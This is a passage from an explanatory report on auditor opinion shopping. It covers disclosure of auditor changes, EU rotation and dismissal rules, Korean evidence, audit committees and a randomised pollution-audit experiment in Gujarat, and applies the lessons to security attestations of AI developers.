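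A notice that reports only a dismissal is much weaker evidence of shopping than one that also reports a disagreement. If Lennox is right that shopping lay behind 17% of dismissals, an investor who treated every dismissal as shopping would be wrong about five times in six. Most companies can therefore change auditors without arousing much suspicion, and so can shoppers that have no disagreement to report.

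Disclosing a change of auditor does not stop opinion shopping. Researchers found shopping while the 1988 disclosure rules were in force: Lennox in dismissals from the late 1990s, and Newton and colleagues in dismissals from 2005 to 2011. Disclosure may still reduce shopping, since it might have been more common without the rules.

That reply is fair but hard to test, because all listed American companies had to follow the same rules. Lennox found shopping in Britain too, where the disclosure rules were looser, but even a clear difference in rates between the two countries would be hard to attribute to disclosure, because their courts and audit firms also differ in many ways. Comparing American companies before and after 1988 would be better, but there seems to be no clean baseline, because the American studies from before that date compared the wrong opinions and, as Smith and Nichols show,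 companies were already disclosing some disagreements by then.

The case for disclosure therefore rests on one old finding about share prices and a plausible account of why managers would care. That is enough to expect some deterrence among companies that would have to disclose a disagreement with their auditor, but there is little reason to expect much among other companies.

### Disclosure in a confidential attestation

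A reader of attestation letters would benefit most from knowing how many assessors a company had tried. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 400 of them flawed, about 30% of the clean letters were false when each company could privately try up to three assessors who erred independently. If each company had to publish the outcome of every attempt, the reader could separate the letters:

| Clean letter came from | Flawed companies | Sound companies | Letters that are false |
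|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 120 | 570 | 17% |
| Second assessor | 84 | 29 | 75% |
| Third assessor | 59 | 1 | 98% |

A company that failed once would gain little from a clean letter that three in four readers should disbelieve. The 30 sound companies that failed their first assessment by mistake would suffer, because they could no longer easily clear their names. Publishing only that a company had changed assessors would deter shopping much less, because readers could not tell companies that left over price from those that left after failing.

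Most of the American notice could be adopted here without helping an attacker. A thief learns nothing useful from the assessors' names, the dates, who ended the engagement or which committee approved the decision. The conclusion of an earlier assessment is more sensitive, since an adverse one marks the company as an easier target. But it does not reveal where the weaknesses are, and an attacker capable of stealing model weights will probably be probing the company anyway. The same is true of a plain statement that the company and its former assessor disagreed, or that the company had consulted the new assessor about the disputed point before hiring it.

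Disclosing the subject of the dispute, however, can create a security risk. Suppose the assessor believes that contractors could copy the weights through the backup system, and the developer believes that its monitoring would catch them. Even a short description of that disagreement would show a thief a promising route. Other disputes are harmless to describe, such as whether the assessor had enough time, or whether a flaw repaired in March counts against a period that ended in June. For disputes about scope, the risk depends on the wording. Readers are warned if the disclosure says "The developer would not allow a test that the assessor considered necessary", but naming the system that the assessor could not test would also help a thief.

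American law already makes a similar distinction for cyber attacks. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that a listed company must report the nature, scope, timing and impact of a material attack, but may leave out technical detail that would hamper its response or repairs. The Attorney General can also delay the notice by up to 30 days if it would endanger national security or public safety, then by up to another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases by up to a further 60. A company in dispute with its security assessor could likewise disclose at once that a dispute exists, and disclose its subject after the repair.

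The company would decide what was too sensitive to publish, and a company shopping for a favorable opinion would be tempted to withhold everything. A letter from the former assessor would be some check, if the assessor's contract let it state whether it agreed with the notice and whether the omissions were justified. The details could also go privately to an authority. When an auditor reports suspected illegal acts to the SEC under Rule 10A-1, the report is nonpublic and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and according to the text on FindLaw it does not replace the auditor's duties under Item 304. But private reporting works only if some authority is entitled to receive the details, and there may be no such authority for a company that commissions a voluntary security attestation.

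The American notice also depends on a change that outsiders could in principle detect. A listed company has to publish audited accounts every year, so it always needs an auditor. Nobody expects a developer to have a security assessor at any given moment, and if a developer drops its first assessor before publishing a letter, nothing the public knew about has changed. To catch that case, the duty to disclose would have to begin when the developer hires an assessor.

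## Does mandatory rotation prevent shopping?

A company that keeps a lenient auditor has no auditor change to disclose. Mandatory rotation, a legal limit on how many years one audit firm may serve the same company, at least forces such a company to find another auditor eventually. The European Union has such a limit, while the United States considered one and dropped it. EU law also restricts companies' ability to dismiss their auditors. This restriction gets less attention but is more directly relevant to opinion shopping.

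### The European rules

Article 17 of EU Regulation 537/2014 limits how long listed companies, banks, insurers and other "public-interest entities" can keep the same auditor. A company appoints its auditor for at least a year and may renew the appointment, but for no more than ten years in total. The audit firm and the other members of its network within the Union may not audit the company for the next four years. If a firm first audited a company's accounts for 2017, the last accounts it can audit before the break are those for 2026.

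A company cannot reset its auditor's tenure with a short break. According to guidance from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, an auditor that returns after less than four years must add its earlier years to the later ones.

Member states may set a shorter limit or allow a much longer one. *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022), a summary by the profession's European body, Accountancy Europe, lists two possible extensions. A company may keep its auditor for 20 years if it puts the audit out to public tender after the first ten, or for 24 if at that point it appoints two auditors to work jointly. In the example, the auditor's last year would become 2036 or 2040, and the regulator could exceptionally grant up to two more years. The incumbent may win the tender, so a company in a country that allows the 20-year extension need only change its auditor once in that time.

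Under Article 38 of a separate law, the Audit Directive (European Union, 2026, consolidated text), a company may dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedures. If the auditor is dismissed or resigns during the term, the company and the auditor must each tell the authority that oversees auditors and explain why.

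Rietberg's manufacturer, which replaced an auditor for insisting on combining two sets of accounts, would have broken Article 38. Article 17 would have affected it only if the auditor had already served for ten years. Article 38 also weakens threats of dismissal. If it cut the added risk of dismissal in the earlier calculation from 50 percentage points to 10, an auditor would gain by yielding only if the chance of exposure was below 1.6%, instead of 8%.

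An auditor's protection from dismissal ends with its term. The company can then decline to renew the appointment, and Article 38 does not require it to explain why. It could also claim to be leaving over fees. With one-year terms, the auditor is safe only until it has signed the accounts. Even this short protection still helps. The American dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping tended to come late in the financial year, and a European company that had to wait for the end of the term would receive the unwelcome opinion at least once. Article 17 lets member states require a first term of more than one year, which would make the protection last longer.

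The ten-year limit has not changed since it took effect. Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* (2016), an entry in a legal database, dates the present wording from 17 June 2016, and the European Union text still contained that wording in June 2026. An amendment to Article 38 added disputes about sustainability reporting to the disagreements that cannot justify dismissing an auditor.

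### What a fixed end does to the auditor's incentives

In DeAngelo's account, a client has leverage because its auditor expects future profit from the engagement, and that profit shrinks as a known end date approaches. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example, who lost $1.6 million on the first audit, has a ten-year limit and earns the money back evenly over the other nine audits. After the first audit it has $1.6 million to lose, and gives in to the client if the chance of exposure is below 8%. After the fifth it has about $0.9 million to lose, and the threshold is about 4.4%. By the tenth audit it has no future fees to lose, so the client gains no leverage by threatening to dismiss it.

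Lee's (2025) study of South Korea, *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates*, makes a similar argument and adds that a departure required by law does not damage an auditor's reputation. The auditor also knows that a successor will soon go through the same books. In the EU, the auditor must give the successor access to its earlier detailed reports to the company's audit committee. A problem that the auditor agreed to overlook is therefore more likely to come out.

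These benefits come late in the engagement. A tenure limit does little in the early years, when the auditor has the most to lose, and each rotation starts those years again with a new auditor.

Rotation can also reduce shopping by selection, though perhaps not by much. The three honest assessors in the earlier example catch flaws 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Without a limit, a flawed company keeps the most lenient one and passes half the time. Under the European limit, it could use that assessor for ten years, move to the next most lenient for four, and then go back. It would pass 50% of the time in the ten years and 30% in the four, or about 44% overall. With the extension to 20 years, it would pass about 47% of the time. If it drew an assessor at random, it would pass 30% of the time.

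### What a forced change costs

A new auditor knows less about the client and is easier to fool. *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* (Lee et al., 2024) cites Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), who found that auditors were less likely to have issued a going-concern warning before a client's bankruptcy when the engagement was in its early years. The auditors could have missed the problems or yielded to the client. Mandatory rotation gives every company more of these early years. But some companies in such a study chose their new auditor to avoid a warning, so the finding may exaggerate the harm when the law sets the date of the change.

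Lee describes an argument by Arruñada and Paz-Ares (1997) that an outgoing auditor may leave a client's problems for its successor to discover. An auditor with no fees to protect has less reason to please the client but also less reason to start a dispute.

A more direct objection is that rotation makes companies choose auditors more often. Each choice gives them a chance to find a lenient auditor, and auditors who want the business have a reason to appear accommodating. Lee recounts that when South Korea introduced rotation in 2006, Samjung-KPMG built a showroom to demonstrate its audit procedures and gave tailored presentations to prospective clients. One of its partners expected that audit firms' revenue rankings could "shift dramatically".

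Most of the shopping for opinions on financial controls that Newton and colleagues found was in cities where auditors competed closely. Wilkins, in the American Accounting Association press release, said that this should "give pause" to anyone who expects the extra competition from rotation to be a good thing. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because rotation puts more clients up for bidding at once and excludes each client's current auditor, but does not add auditors to a city.

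Rotation might even give companies an excuse for opinion shopping. Newton and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Deloitte, who warned that companies could "portray a voluntary change in auditors as obligatory". The warning came from an interested party, since large audit firms stood to lose old clients under rotation. It also applies poorly to early changes, because anyone who knows when an auditor started can tell that a ten-year limit did not require a change in the fifth year.

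The warning is more convincing near the limit. A company that changes auditors in the eighth or ninth year can say that it wanted to avoid a rush of tenders. At the limit, it needs no excuse for changing and can choose the most lenient bidder. Investors and the new auditor, whose reactions restrain shopping in Lu's model, have much less reason to react to a switch that the law required.

### The American proposal

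The PCAOB raised the idea of mandatory rotation in August 2011 in a concept release, which asks for comments before the regulator proposes any rule. Doty (2011), in *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, called rotation a possible "counterweight" to the conflict created when the client pays the auditor. He said he was concerned about the long association between the largest audit firms and their major clients, whereas most American research on shopping had looked at companies that change auditors.

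The response to mandatory rotation was hostile. An article in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that none of the 684 comment letters wholeheartedly supported it. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* names companies, audit committees and accounting firms as the opponents, all of which would have borne the cost or inconvenience. The letters are therefore better evidence of how unpopular rotation was than of whether it would have worked.

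In July 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation or requiring a company to use a particular audit firm, according to Marcum's *U.S. House of Representatives Blocks Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2013). The Senate had not taken up the bill when the Journal of Accountancy (2013) reported on it that September, but the PCAOB, which had never formally proposed a rule, dropped the idea anyway. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won't push on audit rotation* reported that in February 2014 Doty told the SEC the board had no "active project" on a term limit for auditors.

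### Rotation and audit quality

Most studies of rotation measure audit quality, usually by discretionary accruals or by how often auditors give warnings, rather than shopping itself. Rotation could stop companies from keeping lenient auditors and still make audits worse, because more auditors would be new to their clients. It could also improve the average audit while companies with something to hide kept shopping for lenient auditors.

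There is little research on the European reform itself. De Jong and others (2020), the most recent study that Lee and colleagues review, found lower audit quality in the early years of an engagement in the Netherlands. Horton and others (2018) found no significant change in European share prices around the announcements of mandatory rotation. Investors may have thought the reform harmless, or they may have expected companies to use extensions to the rotation deadline. Lee and colleagues note that transitional rules and extensions make it unclear how often companies in Belgium, France and Portugal have had to rotate.

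Italy has a longer record, having required listed companies to rotate auditors since 1975. Companies appoint an auditor for three years, can renew twice, and must change after nine years. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Cameran and others (2015) found that incoming auditors worked more hours than usual, charged less, and accepted larger abnormal (discretionary) accruals. The low fees look like the low-balling in DeAngelo's model, and the accruals suggest worse audits.

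Corbella and others (2015) used a larger sample of Italian companies and reached the opposite result. After controlling for audit fees, they found smaller abnormal accruals with rotation. That control may matter a good deal, because if rotation harms audits partly by driving fees down, comparing companies that pay the same fee leaves out some of the harm.

In another Italian study, Cameran and others (2016) found that auditors were more cautious in the last years of their tenure than in the first. That could be because they yield less as the end approaches, but it could also be because they learn the business over nine years, in which case rotation removes them when they are at their best. Horton and others (2020) found that changing the audit firm brought no improvement beyond that from changing the partner in charge, which European companies already have to do at least every seven years.

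Spain adopted a mandatory rotation rule in 1988 but withdrew it in 1995, before it took effect. Ruiz-Barbadillo and others (2009) found no significant change in going-concern opinions between 1991–1994, when auditors still expected a limit on their tenure, and 1995–2000, when they did not. If expecting a limit had made auditors more willing to issue going-concern warnings, they should have issued fewer after Spain withdrew the rule. The result counts somewhat against the incentive argument, but auditors may not have taken a distant limit very seriously, and no company ever had to change auditors.

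From 2006, listed companies in South Korea could keep an auditor for only six years. The limit counted years already served, so a company that had used the same firm since 2000 had to replace it at once. Kwon and others (2014) found that audit hours and fees rose but audit quality did not. Mali and Lim (2018) found no improvement either. Kim and others (2019) found that companies could raise equity more cheaply, a sign that investors trusted the accounts more, whether or not the accounts were more reliable. The Korean legislature voted in 2009 to abolish the rule from 2011, after the financial regulator complained that it raised costs and gave poor value.

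Across these countries, the evidence that mandatory rotation improves audits is weak, and the evidence that it raises costs is somewhat stronger. The recurring problem arises in the new auditor's first few years.

### Rotation and shopping in South Korea

South Korea also provides the most direct evidence on shopping, because it had a second rule, mandatory retention, that required a company to keep its auditor for three consecutive years. The rule applied to companies on the main stock exchange from 1997 and on the smaller KOSDAQ market from 2002. Like the European limit on dismissal, it protected auditors from sudden removal, but it was stricter because it applied whatever the company's reasons for wanting to change auditors.

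Lee and colleagues applied a version of Lennox's method to 12,867 company-years between 2000 and 2009. Qualified and adverse opinions are very rare in South Korea, so the researchers counted an opinion as favourable only if it was unqualified and free of harmful comments, such as a warning about the company's dealings with related businesses. Shopping fell when companies had to keep their auditors, but rose again when mandatory rotation was added, offsetting the earlier fall.

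The finding on retention is better supported than the one on rotation. For two years of the sample, companies on one market had to keep their auditors and companies on the other did not, so the study can compare the two groups. Rotation began on both markets in 2006, so the study has to compare the years before with the years after. The later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when more companies would have had bad news to hide.

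Lee later examined 7,456 company-years in which the law dictated whether the company kept or changed its auditor. For each one, Lee estimated whether keeping or changing the auditor would give the company a better chance of a favourable opinion. If the law required the more favourable choice, Lee classed the company as a "disguised" opinion shopper.

| What the law required | Company-years | Share where this suited the company | Did those companies get better opinions than the others? |
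|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the auditor | 6,962 | 58% | Yes |
| Change the auditor | 494 | 36% | No clear difference |

The advantage under retention was modest. The published coefficient implies that if retention suited a company with a 55% chance of an unfavourable opinion, about the sample average, that chance would fall to about 50%. Companies that retention suited also had larger discretionary accruals and more irregular figures, and were less likely to change auditors once they were free to. Lee interprets their staying as a reward to the auditor for leniency.

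This finding is compatible with the 2024 study, which found that retention reduced shopping and rotation increased it, because the two address different questions. Retention may reduce shopping overall by preventing companies from dismissing strict auditors, while still benefiting companies that already have lenient ones. Rotation may increase shopping among companies that are free to choose, since so many auditors are looking for new clients, without helping the companies that the law has just forced to switch. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at companies that could decide for themselves.

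The evidence does not fully support Lee's label of "shoppers". It would apply to 58% of companies merely because the law suited them, even though a company in the second year of a compulsory three-year term is not choosing its auditor. Some may have picked a pliable auditor at the start of the term, but Lee does not observe the motive for that choice. The estimates also depend heavily on the previous year's opinion, as in the American studies. With only 494 forced changes, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from rotation to the companies it suited.

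Taken at face value, the Korean results suggest that protecting auditors from dismissal works better than limiting their tenure. But they come from one country and largely one method. The European rule is also weaker than the Korean one because a company may appoint its auditor for a single year. Under both rules, the company still picks the auditor when a term begins, so it can choose a lenient one and then legally keep it.

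## Does it help if an audit committee appoints the auditor?

Mandatory rotation makes a company choose auditors more often, but it leaves the choice with the company. A finance director whose bonus depends on reported profit has a reason to want a lenient auditor. An outside director with no bonus has less to gain from one, and may damage their reputation if the accounts turn out to be false. The United States and the European Union have tried to shift the choice from managers to outside directors by giving it to an audit committee.

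### The American and European rules

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, implemented by the SEC's Rule 10A-3 in 2003, bars stock exchanges from listing a company's securities unless its audit committee meets certain standards. The committee must be "directly responsible" for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, including settling disagreements between managers and the auditor over financial reporting, according to Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees*. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* adds that every member must be independent, the auditor must report directly to the committee, and the committee must have the money and authority to hire its own advisers. The committee also needs a procedure for handling complaints about the company's accounting.

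Under section 301, Rietberg's manufacturer would have found it harder to replace its auditor. The dispute over its subsidiary would have gone to the audit committee, and the finance staff could not have dismissed the auditor themselves.

In the European Union, shareholders formally appoint the auditor, but Article 16 of Regulation 537/2014 gives the audit committee control over what they vote on. According to guidance from CEAOB (2021), a company that wants a new auditor must normally hold a tender, and the committee is responsible for it. The company sets its selection criteria at the start, may not change them later, and may not exclude audit firms for being small. The committee then recommends at least two candidates to the board, says which it prefers and why, and declares that no third party has influenced it. If the regulator asks, the company must be able to show that the process was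 fair.

A written record makes it awkward for an audit committee to choose an auditor because the auditor promised to be lenient. The committee can still do so, because CEAOB's suggested criteria include "ease of communication and interaction" with the company, and an agreeable auditor will score well on that.

The tender rule also has two large gaps. A company does not need a tender to renew its auditor's appointment within the first ten years, so it can keep a lenient one. Smaller companies are exempt, including any whose market value averaged less than €200 million over the last three years. In the American studies, going-concern shopping was most evident among troubled companies, often with smaller audit firms. If Europe is similar, the exemption may cover many of the companies most likely to shop.

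### Did committees object to shopping?

American companies had audit committees long before 2002, though the law gave them less power. Lennox searched each public notice of an auditor change from 1996 to 1998 for a statement that the audit committee had recommended or approved it. Of the 828 auditor dismissals he studied, 684 were at companies with an audit committee.

| Dismissals at companies with a committee | Number | Committee approved |
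|---|---|---|
| Classed as shopping | 98 | 37 (38%) |
| Other | 586 | 379 (65%) |

If a dismissal notice does not mention the audit committee's approval, the committee may have objected, or nobody may have asked it. Lennox tried to distinguish these cases by counting committee meetings. In the year of a dismissal, committees that approved it met an average of 0.55 more times than in other years, and committees that did not approve it met 0.26 more times. The smaller increase suggests that at least some of the committees that did not approve the dismissal had discussed it. Committees also met about as often when the dismissal looked like opinion shopping as when it did not. Lennox infers that they took part equally often in both kinds of dismissal but objected more to those that looked like shopping.

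This is plausible, but the number of meetings is a crude guide to what people discussed, since a committee at a troubled company has many reasons to meet. Lennox allowed for this by replacing the actual number of meetings with the number predicted from the company's size. But size may affect approval in other ways, for instance if large companies record it more carefully.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison includes only companies that dismissed their auditors. In 61 of the 98 apparent cases of shopping, the company did this without any recorded approval from its committee. If a committee blocked a dismissal, the company kept its auditor and does not appear in the table. The study therefore provides evidence that committees were reluctant to endorse shopping, but it cannot measure how often they prevented it. Lennox classed 14% of dismissals as shopping at companies with a committee,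 and about 30% at the rest. This difference could suggest deterrence, but it was no longer significant once he allowed for company size.

### Why independent members left

Lennox also checked which committee members left. Committees averaged nearly three members, and about a quarter of members left during the year of the dismissal. Independent members were more likely to leave when the committee had apparently disapproved of a dismissal that looked like shopping. He counted members as independent if they had no known tie to management, such as a family relationship, a past job at the company or a senior post at a major customer.

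Managers may have removed the members who objected, to gain more control over the next decision, or the members may have resigned because they did not want their names attached to what the company was doing. Lennox could not tell which explanation was right, because companies did not disclose whether a member had resigned or been pushed out, or how each member had voted. Either way, the committee lost the people most likely to object next time.

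Lennox predicted objections, largely from how much each dismissal looked like shopping, rather than observing them directly. His finding is therefore that independent committee members left more often after dismissals that looked like shopping. Directors who did not sit on the committee showed no such pattern, and the result held when he allowed for the company's financial health, which suggests that the members were not simply leaving failing companies.

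The contrast with members who had ties to management is less certain. Their departures were not significantly related to disapproval, but the estimate was in the same direction, and they made up only 28% of members, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. The two estimates are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

### Protection after a going-concern opinion

A study that includes auditors who kept their clients gives better evidence of whether committees protect auditors. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, examined what happened after the largest audit firms, then the Big Six, issued new going-concern opinions between 1988 and 1999. Committees protected auditors from dismissal more effectively when their members were more independent, had more governance expertise, and owned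 less of the company's stock. The last result makes sense because members with large holdings, like managers, lose money when a warning lowers the share price.

This is better evidence than Lennox's that a committee can protect an auditor, and it concerns the moment when the auditor most needs protection. But it does not prove that the committee's independence was the cause, because a company whose managers accept criticism may both appoint independent directors and keep an auditor who has criticised it. Lennox cites Klein (2002), which found that managers' economic incentives help determine how independent a committee is.

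An auditor who expects protection should also be more willing to give a warning. Carcello and Neal (2000), which Lennox cites, found that auditors of distressed companies gave going-concern opinions more often when the audit committee was independent of management.

The pattern seems to have weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between the committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after going-concern opinions. The chance of receiving such an opinion also did not depend on the committee's expertise or its other characteristics. The law may be part of the reason, because it requires every listed company to have an independent committee, so independence varies too little to explain much. That would be good news, since every listed company would then have the protection. But it does not explain the result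 for accounting expertise, which still varied between committees.

The reform did not end opinion shopping, which several studies still found after 2002. Choi and colleagues suggest that managers could have kept their influence by having the company appoint committee members who readily support the auditors that managers prefer.

### Who chooses in practice

Researchers have also studied how companies choose an auditor by watching the process or asking about it. *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* (Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues, 2013) followed one company as it sought proposals from competing audit firms. Management remained the main decision-maker, although the reforms had given the decision to the audit committee. A study of one company cannot show how common this is, but later research found much the same elsewhere.

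*The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024), a doctoral thesis, studied eight Dutch companies that chose new auditors between 2019 and 2022, seven of them under the EU rules. It draws on internal documents such as scorecards and on interviews with 29 people, including finance directors, committee members and the auditors who won the work.

The companies followed the formal steps carefully. Each set up a selection group to run the tender and recommend an auditor to the audit committee. The group always included the finance director and the audit committee's chair, but most of its members were managers. Managers conducted most of the interviews with candidates, and usually only one audit committee member attended the final presentations. In one company each member of the group had a vote, which gave the audit committee a quarter of the votes. In all eight cases management had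 the most influence.

The managers argued that they would work with the auditor every day, while the committee would see it about five times a year. Committee members mostly accepted this, and one said that agreeing on the criteria beforehand and meeting the auditors privately kept the committee off management's "leash". But there were few such private meetings, and the scorecards did more to make the process look formal than to decide the result. People saw little difference in quality between the large firms, so they chose the lead auditor they thought they could work with.

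A company can want a good working relationship with its auditor without shopping for an opinion. Vandennieuwenhuysen argues that trust can improve an audit because people share information more freely, and one committee member wanted a lead auditor who was easy to work with but also sufficiently critical. Nobody showed that any of the eight companies wanted a lenient auditor, but a company that did could have run exactly the same process. In at least one case, however, a committee member overruled a finance director's strong preference and chose a firm with a better reputation.

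American auditors describe a similar division of power. For a recent study, researchers interviewed 21 Big Four partners averaging almost 27 years' experience. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, the partners thought committees had become more diligent, independent and technically capable, but that the chief executive or finance director often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and dismissing the auditor. These are the partners' impressions, but because they compete for clients, they have good reason to know whom they need to please.

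The law also makes the committee responsible for the auditor's fees, but Elaine Mauldin, who worked on a study of fee negotiations, told Whitehouse (2014) that at many companies "it is still primarily the CFO who calls the shots". The auditor's expected future profit depends on those fees, so a CFO who controls them keeps some of the leverage that section 301 was meant to remove.

*Who Makes the Decision?*, a dissertation on auditor choices made after 2002, found that chief executives' influence was linked to choosing higher-quality auditors, and finance directors' influence to choosing lower-quality ones. Keeping the finance director out of the decision may therefore matter more than excluding all managers.

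Audit committee members seem to have the right priorities when choosing an auditor. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, gave them a series of choices between auditors in which they had to give up one good feature to get another. They valued accuracy most, closely followed by good communication, and put both ahead of the auditor's experience and inspection record. However, they can judge communication during a tender but may not learn how accurate an auditor is until years later, if at all.

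### What a committee needs

A committee is most likely to prevent shopping if managers cannot remove its members, it has its own sources of information, and its members are liable when they fail.

Security from removal matters because a committee member's objection achieves little if the member loses the seat and the auditor is dismissed anyway. Legal independence does not guarantee that security. A director with no financial tie to the company may still be the chief executive's friend, or hope for another term. Some ties are also hard to see, and Lennox notes that Enron's filings did not disclose its contributions to organisations linked to two members of its audit committee.

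The committee needs information from the start, when it considers the list of candidates. Suppose the candidates are the three honest assessors from the earlier example, who catch flaws 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and that managers know which is which. Managers want the most lenient, while the committee wants the strictest.

| Who chooses the assessor | Chance that a flawed company passes |
|---|---|
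| Managers | 50% |
| Committee, from managers' shortlist of the two most lenient, without knowing which is stricter | 40% |
| Committee, from the same shortlist, knowing which is stricter | 30% |
| Committee, from all three, without knowing which is strictest | 30% |
| Committee, from all three, knowing which is strictest | 10% |

A well-informed committee that accepts the managers' shortlist does no better than one that picks at random from the full list. To get most of the benefit, the committee has to draw up the list itself and find out how strict each candidate is.

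An audit committee also needs information after it appoints the auditor. The partners in the American interviews said that auditors usually settle contentious accounting issues with managers before the committee hears of them. By then the auditor may have given way, and the committee will see only the agreed answer. The partners also said that committees often know little about cybersecurity and rely on the auditor to teach them. A committee choosing a security assessor could easily end up learning the subject from the firm whose work it is supposed to judge. Hiring its own adviser, as Rule 10A-3 allows, would help the committee.

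The risk of being sued gives committee members a reason to act on what they know. American courts have held them to a higher standard of care than other outside directors, partly because they see inside accounting information. In a 1996 case that Lennox cites, the plaintiffs accused a committee of being "wilfully blind" in overseeing the auditor. But liability can also encourage members to leave the committee instead of objecting. Lennox points out that a member who steps down faces less risk of a lawsuit, even while staying on the board. A duty to explain such departures publicly would make leaving less attractive.

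A private company may lack all three conditions. Rule 10A-3 binds only listed companies, and Article 16 covers the same public-interest entities as the European rotation limit. Other companies may have no audit committee, or one whose members can be removed by a founder or a few large investors. Those investors may want a clean opinion as much as the managers do, especially shortly before they sell their shares.

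Information is the easiest of the three for a private company to supply. Its contract with the assessor can require the full report to go straight to the committee and let the two meet without managers. Protection from removal is harder, because owners who control the board, as an AI developer's founders might, can usually change the rules that protect committee members. Liability is harder still when the attestation is confidential. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, but the people relying on the letter may be customers or the public, who would struggle to prove that the committee ignored a warning they were not allowed to read.

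## What happens when the company cannot choose its auditor?

Even an independent audit committee is part of the company. A more drastic remedy is to let an outsider, such as a regulator, pick the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Their field experiment is better evidence than any available on disclosure, rotation or audit committees, because they randomly selected which plants lost the right to choose their auditor and could check the auditors' figures against independent measurements.

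### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring a yearly environmental audit from plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The system already had several safeguards against dishonest auditing. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, compared with ten in Europe. Each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate, and the regulator could void its reports on other plants.

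Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that still chose their own auditors during the experiment reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the readings they reported.

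### The experiment

The sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules as a control group.

Under the new rules, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it found. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings for the same pollutants at the same places.

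In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know this would happen, and the results did not affect their pay.

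### False reports and actual pollution

The auditors' readings at the control plants clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. For fine particles in boiler fumes, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges reported 59%.

The colleges' readings did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if plants had been cutting pollution just enough to comply. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors apparently wrote down a figure just under the limit without measuring anything, even at clean plants.

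Across all pollutants, the new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. These figures follow from the published estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | According to the auditor | According to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two groups of plants and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. Plants choosing lenient but honest auditors cannot easily explain this, because an honest firm would judge both groups by the same standard. The result is the clearest evidence so far that auditors adjust their findings to suit whoever hires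 them. A stricter test that also accounted for each plant's actual pollution found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

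Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit. It did so more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. The size of the average improvement is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

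The new rules did not increase the share of plants that submitted an audit. In both groups, about three in ten plants filed none in a typical year, though some of these had closed or claimed the requirement did not apply to them.

### How much did assignment achieve?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements together because they had too few plants to test each separately.

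They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant cannot choose its auditor, it can still bribe the one it gets, and an auditor with a higher fee can still keep the money without measuring anything. If plants keep the choice, a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor business, however often someone checks its work. In terms of the earlier calculation, assignment reduces the income an auditor loses by being honest, while repeat measurements raise the chance of getting caught.

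Some of the evidence separates the effects of the parts, though less reliably than a randomised test would. Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution in the first year, before they were rewarded for accuracy, so the rest of the package had some effect. When the reward began, their reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The timing suggests that the reward mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time.

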